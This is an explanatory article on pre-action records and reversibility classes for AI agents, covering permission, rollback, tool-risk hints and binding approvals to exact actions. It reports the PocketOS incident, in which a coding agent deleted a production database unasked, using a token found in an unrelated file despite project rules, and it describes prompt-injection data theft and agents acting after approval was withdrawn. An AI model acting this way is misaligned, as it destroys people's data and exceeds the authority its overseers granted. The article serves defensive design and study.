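# Pre-action records for irreversible actions by AI agents: permission, cost, dependencies, rollback and evidence of safety

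## What is a pre-action record, and why require one?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps toward a goal and carries them out through other software. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "delete this file" or "pay this account". The surrounding software passes these requests to a database, a bank or a mail server. Most tool calls only read something or make changes that a person can easily undo. But an agent can also delete the last copy of a database, send money or publish a message. Here, an action is irreversible if the party that took it cannot restore what it changed with the authority and recovery tools it has. Reversibility is a matter of degree, and one party may easily repair a loss that another cannot repair at all.

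A pre-action record is a structured statement about one proposed action. The agent, or the software around it, completes the record before the action runs, and a separate component checks it. The record gives the exact content of the action and then covers five fields:

- Permission: who authorized this particular action, and on what authority.
- Cost: what the action will spend or destroy, including the cost if it hits the wrong target.
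- Dependencies: the conditions the action relies on, and whatever else relies on the thing it changes.
- Rollback: how to restore the earlier state or, where nobody can, what would offset the damage (a refund less a fee, for instance).
- Evidence of safety: the results of tests, lookups or a dry run, which is a rehearsal that reports the expected effects without causing them.

A pre-action record is also called a pre-state specification, because much of it describes the state of the affected system just before the action (the pre-state). There seems to be no standard under either name. Designers have worked out the parts separately, in protocol drafts and research prototypes from 2026 and in much older work on transactions and authorization.

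Writing down conditions before acting is an old habit in computing. In 1969 Tony Hoare proposed a logic of programs whose basic statement, in today's notation, is {P} C {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before command C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For a withdrawal of 50 from an account that must not go negative, P is "the balance is at least 50". Two years later Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described STRIPS, a planning program for robots, in which every action lists its preconditions and the facts it makes true or false. In IT departments, an engineer who wants to alter a live system files a change request describing the change, the services it affects and a back-out plan in case it goes wrong, and a colleague or committee signs it off. The pre-action record combines the planner's preconditions with the back-out plan and the signature. Change requests suit people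 who file a few a week, but an agent can make many tool calls a minute, which is a good reason to require a record only before irreversible steps.

### The life of a record

Suppose an agent that handles a firm's invoices is about to pay a supplier €4,200. It first proposes the exact action, giving the amount, currency, account number and invoice number. "Pay the supplier" is too vague, because it could describe several payments, and a checker might approve one while the agent makes another. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and the systems they act on, therefore authorizes actions only in a canonical form, a fixed way of writing them that makes any two comparable.

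Software can fill in some of the record's fields directly, such as the account balance or the status of the invoice. The agent has to supply others, above all its reason for acting. Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, points out that an access token, the credential a program presents to show its rights, specifies what an agent may do but not what the agent believes it is doing. Sato's draft would have the agent submit a structured declaration at each step, with its reasoning and its level of confidence. The declaration is only the agent's own account, so a checker can't treat it as proof of anything else in the record.

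The completed record goes to a decision point, the component that allows the action, refuses it or passes it up to a person. If the bank's systems are down and the decision point cannot confirm the balance, it should refuse. Engineers call this failing closed, and it is one of the six guarantees that *Faramesh* sets out. If the record passes, the decision point issues a single-use permit for this payment only. If the agent then changed the amount to €4,300, the permit would not cover the new payment. *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026) describes a receipt of this kind, which records approval of one exact action and which a system accepts at most once.

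Time may pass between the permit and the payment, especially if a person had to approve it, and someone in accounts may have paid the invoice in the meantime. So the enforcement point, the component that sends the instruction to the bank, rechecks the stated conditions immediately beforehand. If they still hold, it uses up the permit and makes the payment. Otherwise, the record is stale and the agent has to start again.

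The last step is the report, which must allow for an uncertain outcome as well as success and failure. If the connection drops after the instruction has gone out, the payment may or may not have happened, and an agent that assumes failure and tries again may pay twice. Schrock (2026), in *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*, writes that executing systems lack a safe rule for handling uncertain outcomes, for matching evidence to the exact action, and for using up one-time authority. Schrock's text, Sato's and *EP Bounded Capabilities* are all Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and which carry no endorsement from it.

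A log written after an action can contain many of the same facts as a pre-action record. A good log lets an investigator reconstruct what happened and decide who was responsible. Pre-action records, if kept, provide much of the same benefit (*Faramesh* calls for decision records that an auditor can replay). But a log comes too late to stop the action, and it can omit information that a pre-action record would require. For example, checking whether an invoice is still open might prevent a duplicate payment, but software can log that payment from the request and the bank's reply alone, even if nobody checked.

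### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing), an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, which its live customers depended on. An agent on the coding platform Replit had deleted a customer's live data in 2025, but the PocketOS case is unusually easy to follow because there are two first-hand accounts. The founder, Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day, while the data was still missing. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, replied on 28 April with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Both accounts print the same command, but they disagree about many of the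 circumstances.

The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage that holds a database on Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also be used to delete volumes.

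The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the platform instructions. The request contained only the operation, volumeDelete, and the identifier of one volume, and did not name an environment. Because the token was valid, Railway's server ran the deletion at once, as it would have for any deployment script. Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds.

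Some press accounts describe the task differently. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent was working on "infrastructure optimisation" and misread a command to clean up unused resources. Neither detail appears in Crane's post. The difference matters because a misread cleanup command would still be an instruction to delete something, and by Crane's account the agent had no such instruction.

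Railway stored volume backups on the same volume as the data, so the deletion erased them too. Railway had warned in its documentation (copy from February 2026) that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and a customer had raised the danger on the company's forum well before the incident (tlonny, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*). The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails while their customers were arriving to collect cars.

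Railway restored the data. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer sets up any, and that this customer now has all its data again. The deletion had cascaded to the backup entries and made them look unavailable in Railway's interface. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's post announcing the recovery. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. That figure excludes the more than 30 hours when Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Techzine reports that data from the last few months could not be fully recovered, which fits Crane's first post but not what both companies said later.

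The deletion was still irreversible for PocketOS, because its own tools could restore the data only to its January state. Railway could recover more, but PocketOS did not know that on the Friday and so could not have put it in a record.

Railway then changed its API. Customers already had 48 hours to undo deletions made through its dashboard, a feature that Abdelwahab had announced for volumes before the incident, but the API call bypassed this grace period. A reply in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms that the grace period now applies to deletions through both the dashboard and the API, and Railway also delays deleting the backups.

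Crane and Abdelwahab still disagree about tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, down to a single environment of a single project, and that Crane's token had the widest scope available. He concedes that the token-creation process did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists limit where a token works, but none limits it to one kind of operation, so Railway does not seem to have offered the domains-only token that Crane thought he had made. Railway's separate sign-in scheme for third-party apps does have finer permissions.

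### What the five fields would have required

Nobody has rerun the incident with a record in place, so the argument below is counterfactual and is not evidence that a record would have saved the database.

The first difficulty would have been stating exactly what the action was. A checker could not assess a volume identifier alone, so someone or something had to look up which environment and services used that volume. When asked about the deletion afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the volume belonged only to staging.

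For permission, the record would have had to identify a person who wanted this volume deleted, and there was no such person. The agent had only a token, which is a standing permission, granted before anyone had proposed this deletion. A careless decision point might have accepted the token as sufficient. Railway's server did accept it, which was the agreed arrangement for ordinary scripts.

Cost is a weaker safeguard here, because an agent that mistakes a volume for test data will estimate the loss as near zero. Dependencies look more promising. The live application and the backups both relied on the volume, and the agent could have learned this from the platform or its documentation. Since deleting the volume would also delete those backups, the rollback field would have had to name a backup that would survive. As far as PocketOS knew, the best one was three months old. Even a recent one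 would have needed testing, because Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* tells customers that a backup they have never restored is unverified. An agent required to look for a rollback method might also have noticed that the same deletion, made through the dashboard, could be undone for two days.

The agent also had no evidence of safety. It later wrote that it had not verified anything, and much of the press coverage treated this as a confession. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview in which Crane shared his screen, warns that such an explanation may have no causal connection to what happened, and recommends session logs instead. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, but the warning is sound, and it applies equally to what an agent writes before it acts. The model that guessed "staging" could have filled in all five fields from the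 same guess: a test volume, no cost, nothing depends on it, no rollback needed. Such a record is worse than none if the checker only looks for blank fields. It would have helped only if the checker had compared the entries with Railway's own data.

It also matters where the record is checked. Crane's project rules already prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the agent ran one anyway. Even if Cursor had required a record for its own deletion tool, the agent could still have sent the raw request with the token it had found. Crane concludes that the API and the token system have to enforce the limits, because instructions to a model are only advice. To enforce a pre-action record this way, either Railway must refuse any deletion that comes without a permit, or the enforcement point must hold the only token that can delete anything.

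Simpler measures might have been enough. In a legal commentary on the case, Mondaq blames excessive token rights, the lack of a confirmation step, backups kept beside the data and the absence of human approval, and notes that the principles behind all of these are decades older than AI agents. A token confined to staging would probably have stopped the call alone. Railway's remedy was a delay, which makes the deletion reversible for two days and requires nothing from the agent. Where a delay is possible, it surely takes less work than a record and is probably more reliable. But it has to cover every action that could cause the same loss. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help with a database volume replaced by accident that May, and was told in a forum reply that the 48 hours apply to deleting a volume and not to wiping it. The case for a record is strongest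 where a delay is of little use, such as for a payment that has to arrive today or a message that people have already read.

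## Which actions are irreversible, and can a system tell beforehand?

If agents have to file a record only before irreversible actions, someone or something must identify those actions before they run. Automated planning, the branch of AI research that grew up around STRIPS, has a precise definition. Planners describe the world as a set of facts, s. Running an action a produces a new state, a[s], without the facts that the action deletes and with those it adds:

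a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

An action a is reversible in a state s if some sequence of further actions, π, leads back to s, so that π[a[s]] = s. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of loading a package onto a truck. Unloading reverses this for any package and any truck.

Morak and colleagues also define a stricter property, uniform reversibility, which requires that one fixed sequence of actions undo the original action from every starting state in question. Suppose an agent overwrites a customer's address without looking at the old one. The overwrite is reversible, because for each possible old address there is an action that would restore it. But it is not uniformly reversible, because the right undo depends on the old address, which can't be recovered from the new state. The basic definition requires only that an undo exists,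 even if the agent has no way of finding it. Morak and colleagues show that an action is uniformly reversible from every state only if the action and its undo touch nothing beyond the facts in the action's own preconditions. In effect, the preconditions must already contain whatever the action will destroy. A pre-action record that saves the old address also preserves the information needed to undo the overwrite.

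Software can't always work out from a description of the actions whether one is reversible. If the condition on the starting states can be any sentence of first-order logic and the set of objects is open-ended, the question is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly every time. For a fixed list of objects, a program can always answer, but the memory it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the description. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) considers actions whose outcome is uncertain. A more basic obstacle in practice is that all these methods need a complete formal account of what each action does, and nobody has one for a bank or a mail service.

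A system could also learn from experience which actions are irreversible. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) describes a way to do this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. The program practises putting recorded events in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible step probably lies between them. The method needs no human labels, but its answers are approximate. The recordings must also include the irreversible events, which is a problem when the event is the loss of a production database.

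### What the planning definition leaves out

The definition requires "some sequence of actions" but doesn't specify whose, and in the PocketOS case, whether the action was reversible depended on that. The definition also covers only the facts in the model, which rarely include what other people know. For example, deleting a Slack message returns the channel to its earlier state, but anyone who was online may have read the message.

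miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, adds some complications that a yes-or-no answer hides. Many undo options expire: Gmail allows 30 seconds to take back a sent email, Google Calendar keeps deleted events for 30 days, and a Git commit (a saved change to a body of code) is easy to reverse until a developer pushes it to a shared server. An action may also set off others that are harder to reverse, such as an automated build. And an undo can be technically trivial but very expensive, as when a company withdraws a job offer. miclchen complained that although people keep saying irreversible actions need human approval, nobody had classified even the 50 to 100 actions that agents perform most often.

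### The Reversibility Classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a November preprint from the Singapore firm Two Much Labs, proposes five classes for sorting tool calls by reversibility. A call's class depends on who makes the call and in which environment, and it assumes that the call succeeds as requested.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | Act |
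| R1 | Restorable | The acting party writes back a recorded earlier state that nobody outside has seen change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A follow-up step gets close enough to the earlier state, for a price that has a limit and can be worked out beforehand | Ask, unless a budget agreed in advance covers it |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or effort with no known limit; any change to access, credentials, availability or physical state also belongs here | Ask each time |
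| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect, such as a disclosure or the destruction of the only copy | Never act autonomously |

A person may still authorize an R4 action. The label "irreversible" is narrow here, because the acting party usually cannot restore the previous state in R2 and R3 either. The accompanying software requests approval for actions classed R2 or higher and leaves R0 and R1 to the agent software's existing rules.

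Three requirements for exact restoration separate R1 from R2. The system must have recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or a copy made before the action. The acting party must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first requirement but fail the other two.

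The definitions are easiest to follow on ordinary actions. The classifications below apply them directly and are not entries from the authors' own list.

- **A read.** Reading a file inside the company's systems is R0. Fetching a web page is harder to classify, for reasons that matter in the replay described below.
- **A file edit.** This is R1 if the system has saved the old version of a private file and the agent may write it back. In one of the authors' recovery experiments, when the copy could not be made, the edit went back to R4 and the software withheld it.
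- **A refund.** If an agent buys a ticket that the airline will refund less a fixed fee, the purchase is R2, because the cost of getting out is known. If the agent itself issues a refund to a customer, the firm can get the money back only by persuading the customer to pay again, which looks like R3.
- **A deletion.** Moving a private file to a recycle bin is R1, and destroying the only copy is R4. The PocketOS deletion was R4 as far as the company knew on the Friday, but R3 in hindsight, since Railway's staff could recover the data.
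- **An email.** Sending one to an outsider is R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message, because the recipient may have read it. Saving a draft is R1.

If a call has several effects, the highest class applies. Deleting a live database on Railway would therefore not necessarily be R1, even with the 48-hour grace period. The customer could recover the data unaided, but the application would go offline in the meantime, and a change to availability is R3.

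Notifications are hard to classify. Waghmare and Sufi classify the intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, but if a change only triggers a notification as a side effect, they classify the change and ignore the notification. A calendar invitation could fit either rule, and they acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

Many tools, such as a database tool that accepts any command, can do both harmless and destructive things depending on their arguments, the details the agent supplies in each call. Each tool therefore starts with the class of the worst thing it can do, and an ordered list of rules can lower the class for particular arguments. The first matching rule applies, and if none matches, the starting class stands. A lowering rule should describe a narrow form known to be safe, not just check that dangerous words are absent. For example, a database query that begins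 with SELECT, the command for reading, may still call a function that changes something.

The classifier fails closed by assigning R4 to any call it doesn't recognize, unless a trusted source has described the tool. An operator can lower a call's class by documenting a reason, such as a backup made before the call, but can't lower the class of a disclosure. The classifier gave the expected class in all 738 tests of its rules. Because the expected classes came from the same rules, the tests show that the software follows the rules but not that the rules are right.

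### The registry and the rating study

Of the 536 tools classified on 20 servers, 333 were placed in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. AI helped write and audit the labels, which are draft judgments about what the tools can do. They don't measure how often agents use the dangerous ones.

To check the labels, Sufi reviewed 150 tools, chosen so that every class was well represented. He rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry in 75 cases (51%), were higher in 67 and were lower in six. These figures don't measure agreement between independent people, because Sufi is a coauthor and, for 139 of the tools, he approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. The authors acknowledge this and don't report the usual agreement statistics. The 51% is also not an estimate for the whole registry, because the sample included every R1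 and R2 tool but only a fraction of the R0 and R4 ones.

Agreement was much higher at the two ends of the scale, R0 and R4, where 58 of 68 ratings matched, than in the three middle classes, where 17 of 80 did. It was lowest in R1. Of the 31 tools that the registry lists as restorable, the review left one in R1 and moved the other 30 higher. Disagreement is most dangerous in R1 because it is the highest class that the software lets through without a new check. If the review is right, an agent could use those 30 tools without that check, even though it cannot fully undo their actions.

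Many differences reportedly came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see the change and who could perform the recovery, which depend on the deployment and can't be determined from a tool's name. The recovery experiments support this, since the documented undo for a Git commit, an R1 tool, failed to restore everything when a merge was in progress. A tool's class in a registry therefore seems good enough to decide that a record is needed, at least in clear cases, but it is poor evidence that a record is unnecessary. POLAR, another 2026 system, avoids fixed labels by searching for an undo sequence when the agent proposes a call.

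### Hints from the tools themselves

Many tools already carry a rough description of their own risk. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard way of connecting agents to outside software. A server offers tools, and a client, the program the agent runs in, calls them. In a March post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers explain the four hints that a server can attach to a tool:

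| Hint | What it tells the client | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something and not merely add to it | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True |

The protocol's current revision dates from 28 July 2026, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement covers other matters, such as the removal of sessions. According to the official C# library's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, all of these properties are hints, and clients should never decide whether to use a tool based on hints from an untrusted server.

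A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files, because nothing in the protocol checks the hint against the tool's behaviour. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. A tool with no hints counts as destructive, unsafe to repeat and open to the outside world. This is already the worst case, so any hint that departs from it can only make the client less careful. A client can therefore ignore an untrusted server's hints without losing any safety, though it loses some convenience.

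Hints from an honest server have limits too. Each hint applies to the tool as a whole, so it is the same whether the agent is deleting a temporary file or a company's only database. None of the four hints indicates whether anyone can undo the action. The author of an email tool could reasonably set destructiveHint to false because sending an email destroys nothing, yet the email cannot be recalled.

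Waghmare and Sufi translated trusted hints into their classes to measure how much this matters. A read-only tool became R0. Among the rest, any tool open to the outside world became R4, a destructive tool in a closed system became R3, and a non-destructive tool in a closed system became R1. They could compare 481 of the 536 tools, and the two labels differed for 118. The hints gave the higher class in 85 cases and the lower in 33. No combination of hints produces R2, the class for compensable tools, so the labels differed for all 13 of those tools in the comparison.

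For 61 tools, the difference between the hints and the registry would have changed whether the software asked for approval. For 41 of them, the hints would have triggered a request that was unnecessary under the registry's labels. For the other 20, the hints would have let a call through without the human review that the registry's labels required. Those 20 include ten tools marked read-only in the hints but R4 in the registry. The registry is itself a draft, so these differences don't show which label was right.

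A tool's hints also describe only that tool, and tools that each look harmless may be unsafe in combination. The Model Context Protocol maintainers cite Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": an agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, encounters text from untrusted sources and can communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in a web page or calendar event that leads the agent to send the private data out. The maintainers conclude that hints can inform a decision but that guarantees require firmer controls, such as blocking network access.

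### Replaying recorded attacks

The classes are useful only if a gate built on them stops harmful actions without constantly interrupting harmless ones. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks: AgentDojo, which tests attacks by planted instructions, and tau-squared-bench, which tests customer service conversations. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They counted the calls in the recordings at which each policy would have asked for approval, without running the agent again.

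The policy tested was a session guard, which takes the agent's earlier actions into account. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 every call that could send data out, unless all the destinations are on an approved list, which was empty in the test. The comparison was a simple rule that requires confirmation before writes and allows reads.

The attacker achieved the goal in 47 of the recorded runs. The action responsible could be identified in 29 of these, and the comparison excludes the other 18. The session guard would have requested approval for that action in all 29 runs, and the read/write rule in 18 of them. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have requested approval 1,904 times and the read/write rule 1,895 times.

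All 11 extra cases involve the web. To fetch a page, an agent sends an address to someone else's server, and the address can carry data. An attacker can persuade the agent to open a link that contains a secret, which leaks as soon as the agent makes the request. The read/write rule allows the request as a read, while the session guard treats it as a possible disclosure. Reclassifying web visits as ordinary reads lowered the guard's score to 18 of 29, the same as the read/write rule's.

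So the improvement comes from one decision about how to class web reads, and remembering the session contributed little. An earlier version of the policy, which put every web visit in R4 whatever the agent had done before, also caught all 29 and made 1,911 requests in the benign runs, seven more than the version that remembers the session. The decision seems right. miclchen, who would let web searches through automatically, notes that even a search query can reveal what the agent is working on. But the decision is a judgment about what counts as an effect, and other teams could adopt it without the classes.

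The overall 0.5% increase in requests comes entirely from AgentDojo. The two policies asked the same number of times in tau-squared-bench, which accounts for 1,112 of the 1,209 benign runs. In AgentDojo's 21 benign runs set in the Slack workplace chat program, requests rose from 34 to 47, while in its office tasks they fell from 28 to 24. An agent that browses the web a lot would probably see an increase closer to the Slack figure (38%) than to the overall one.

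Both policies interrupt often. Of 770 benign runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the guard without a request. Because nobody paused the agent, the replay can't show what would have happened after a pause, or whether a person would have refused the harmful calls.

### The reversibility of a whole task

The Reversibility Classes apply to one call at a time. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, propose a measure for a whole task, to be worked out before the agent starts. Their interest is in users who change their minds while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes:

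- Idempotent (I): the action leaves the world unchanged, as in reading a file. MCP uses the same word more broadly, for any call that is safe to repeat.
- Reversible (R): an exact inverse exists, as with creating a file and deleting it.
- Compensable (K): no exact inverse exists, but a further action gives an acceptable result, as with cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible (X): no compensation exists or it costs too much, as with a settled payment.

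The reversibility ratio of a task T is the share of its available tools that fall in the first two classes:

ρ(T) = (number of I and R tools) / (number of all tools available for T)

If nine of a task's 12 tools only read or make changes that can be undone exactly, the task has a ratio of 0.75. Zhai and colleagues argue that this ratio limits how well any agent can adapt. Suppose a user's new instruction conflicts with an action the agent has already taken. However well the agent plans from then on, compensating for the action will take extra resources if it is compensable, and the agent cannot fully satisfy the instruction if the action is irreversible.

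The lowest classes in the two schemes roughly correspond, with I matching R0 and R matching R1, but the schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4, because a correction does not make the first message unread. Which is better depends on the harm, since a correction is enough for a wrong meeting time but does nothing for a leaked salary. The stricter class is safer for deciding when to require a record, because a system often can't tell beforehand which kind of email it is sending.

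The ratio counts an agent's tools rather than its calls to them. The paper gives (1 − ρ)n as a lower bound on the expected number of actions with an unavoidable cost in a run of n steps. That follows only if the agent uses its risky tools at least in proportion to their number. An agent with one tool for reading and one for sending has a ratio of 0.5. If it reads 49 files and sends one email, the formula gives at least 25 such actions, when there was only one.

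The ratio also ignores the size of the loss. An agent with 19 harmless tools and one that deletes production volumes scores 0.95. The paper's main experiments, 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, don't address either point. They tested a method for absorbing changed instructions, using simulated tools at four ratios from 0.25 to 1. The method wasted 14.6 times fewer steps than starting again, with results of similar quality. The researchers had labelled the tools in advance and did not test whether anyone could assign those labels correctly.

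The ratio makes more sense as a guide to designing a task. An operator can raise it before the agent starts by removing a deletion tool that the task doesn't need, or replacing it with one that moves files to a recycle bin. The Zhai, Li and Wang proposals similarly involve adding compensating actions to existing tools, making actions reversible by default, and leaving irreversible steps until late in the task. Fewer calls then need a record, and the user has more time to notice a mistake before the agent reaches one that does.

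## What permission must the record show?

When the PocketOS agent deleted the production database, its token was valid, but nobody had asked for the deletion. Both facts concern permission, and a record has to keep them apart. For any call an agent proposes, the decision point needs to know:

- whether the agent can call this tool at all
- whether it may use this resource, such as a particular bank account
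- whether it may make this call, with these values, now

Consider again the agent that is about to pay a supplier €4,200. In January, the finance director gave it access to the bank's payment tool and the firm's operating account. This standing permission covers the tool and the account for every payment the agent proposes. In April, a fraudster emails the agent a copy of a genuine invoice with a different account number, and the agent copies that number into the payment. The permission still covers the tool and the account, as it would if the agent were about to pay a genuine invoice that a colleague had paid an hour earlier. The permission doesn't show which payment is correct, because the director knew nothing about any of them when she gave it.

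She could narrow the permission to listed suppliers, with their account numbers, and to payments below €5,000. That would stop the fraudster but not the duplicate. Narrow standing permissions and limits on total spending are worth having, but a standing permission covers a kind of payment, and the firm can still lose money on a payment of that kind.

The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between whether an agent can reach a tool and whether a particular call is permissible given the task, the data and the time. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), agents have no standard mechanism for checking this before each action. The decision depends on the model's training or on whatever input checks the application's developers wrote.

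Standards for requesting this kind of permission exist. OAuth, a widely used system for giving one program limited access to another, ordinarily uses standing permissions called scopes. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a field for finer detail. It explains that a scope is good enough for reading someone's profile but can't express a transfer of 45 euros to one particular merchant. The new field can express that transfer, but something still has to compare those details with the payment that is actually sent.

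European payment law already requires that comparison. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that authentication for a remote electronic payment must link the payment to a specific amount and payee. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* sets out the detailed rules, known as dynamic linking. The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and payee, and generate a code specific to both that becomes invalid if either changes. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees. As worded, that rule would allow €1,000 to move from one payee in the batch to another, because the code covers only the total and the list of payees, and neither would change.

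### Tying an approval to one action

Witchel's UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* is for students who write unattended software, which never shows a permission prompt unless its developers build one. Witchel warns that approving a goal doesn't approve every way of reaching it. A tool with live credentials and the instruction "fix grades and notify everyone" will work out whose grades to change, and to what, while it is already changing them. Witchel's general method is to have the tool prepare the exact action and show it to a person before acting.

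To make the approval fit only this action, the tool records the action as structured data, with the course, the students, the content and any conditions. It puts the data into canonical form so that differences such as the order of the fields don't matter. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* defines such a form for JSON, a common text format for data. The tool then runs the canonical text through a hash function, which produces a short string called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same digest.

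The approval itself is a small record:

| Part of the approval | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Digest of the exact action | Using the approval for a different action |
| Identity of the approver, confirmed by login | Consent from someone with no right to give it, or from the agent itself |
| Expiry time, 15 minutes after issue in the lecture | Using consent long after the approver gave it |
| Nonce, a random number that the system accepts only once | Repeating the action |

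Before relying on the approval, the system also checks that the request is complete, that the course and students exist, and that policy allows this actor to take this type of action. For example, a complete request for real students still fails if policy doesn't allow agents to publish grades.

The digest covers only what the description contains. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the product carried out something the approval didn't cover, sometimes because the user had seen an incomplete version of the command. In the other five, the approval remained usable after something it depended on had changed. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, so the collection can't show how common such flaws are in general.

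### One changed score

In Witchel's class exercise, an unattended course tool is ready to publish grades for 120 students. The tool holds a course ID, an assignment ID, hashes of the student roster and the score file, the number of students and a proposed expiry time. After the instructor approves, one score changes. The class has to decide what the approval covers, what to recheck and which changes need a new approval.

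Suppose the instructor approves at 2:00 and a teaching assistant corrects one score from 78 to 87 at 2:05. The course, assignment, roster and number of students are the same, and the approval has ten minutes left, so an approval tied only to those details would still pass. But the score file now has a different hash. If the tool prepares the description again from the current file, the old approval won't match the new description's digest, and the tool has to stop and request approval again.

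A tool can easily get this check wrong by keeping the description that the instructor approved, which contains the old file hash, and comparing that description's digest with the approval. The two will match even if the score file has since changed, so the tool could publish a score that the instructor never saw. The enforcement point therefore has to hash the file it is about to send. Witchel's sample code does this, and also rechecks the recipients and whether the content is already public.

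The tool could instead keep a frozen copy of the approved file and publish that. Every check would pass, but one student would receive the old score. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the instructor meant to approve. If she meant the gradebook as it stands at publication, the record must also show that the gradebook hasn't changed since she approved it. Publishing the other 119 grades and holding back the corrected one doesn't avoid the problem, because that is a different action from the one she approved.

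Asking again need not take long, because in Witchel's design a tool that stops must return the reason, the state it observed and a proposed next action. The instructor can then see that one score has changed and approve the new version, though she may not check it carefully. If she is away, the tool waits, because an approver's absence never counts as permission.

### Rechecking the conditions

The grade tool can detect the correction because the score is part of what it is about to send. In other cases, the action stays the same but the circumstances change. Muro's *After 'Allow'* describes an agent that prepares a $42,000 supplier payment. The invoice matches the purchase order, the account is verified and the amount is within the agent's limit, so the system allows it. Three minutes later, the firm places the supplier under fraud review. Two minutes after that, the payment reaches execution.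 Its digest still matches, its nonce is unused and a 15-minute approval would have ten minutes left. But the record is stale, and the enforcement point can detect this only if the record lists "no fraud review" as a condition.

Only some changes should make a record stale. Muro points out that the supplier could move its headquarters or replace its chief executive without affecting the payment. Some facts, such as the validity of the purchase order, may only have to be true when the system makes its decision, while others have to stay true until the money leaves. Someone has to decide in advance which facts belong in each group, and what happens if the fraud service is down and the system can't check. Muro leaves the response to an outage to the organization's policy and includes going ahead with the payment among the options. When a payment can't be reversed, blocking it seems much safer.

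Some widely used agent software does little to check that an approval still applies when the tool runs. Santos-Grueiro examined how several frameworks handle an approved call. LangChain's approval feature matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list, and the OpenHands toolkit runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rereads the approval policy or checks outside conditions when the tool runs. OpenAI's agent toolkit ties its decision to the specific call and a fingerprint of its arguments, so it can detect altered arguments but not a new fraud review.

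The agent may not reliably do the rechecking itself. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks in which somebody withdrew the approval or changed a condition partway through. The instructions permitted the action only while the approval and its conditions still held. With no signal that anything had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the action without authority in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. When the service sent a notice in time, the figures fell to one and zero. These results partly reflect the design, since in many of the runs without a signal the agent had no way of discovering the change. When the agents had a tool to look up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol's count fell to two, but Claude Sonnet 5.5, which used the tool less often, still had 22.

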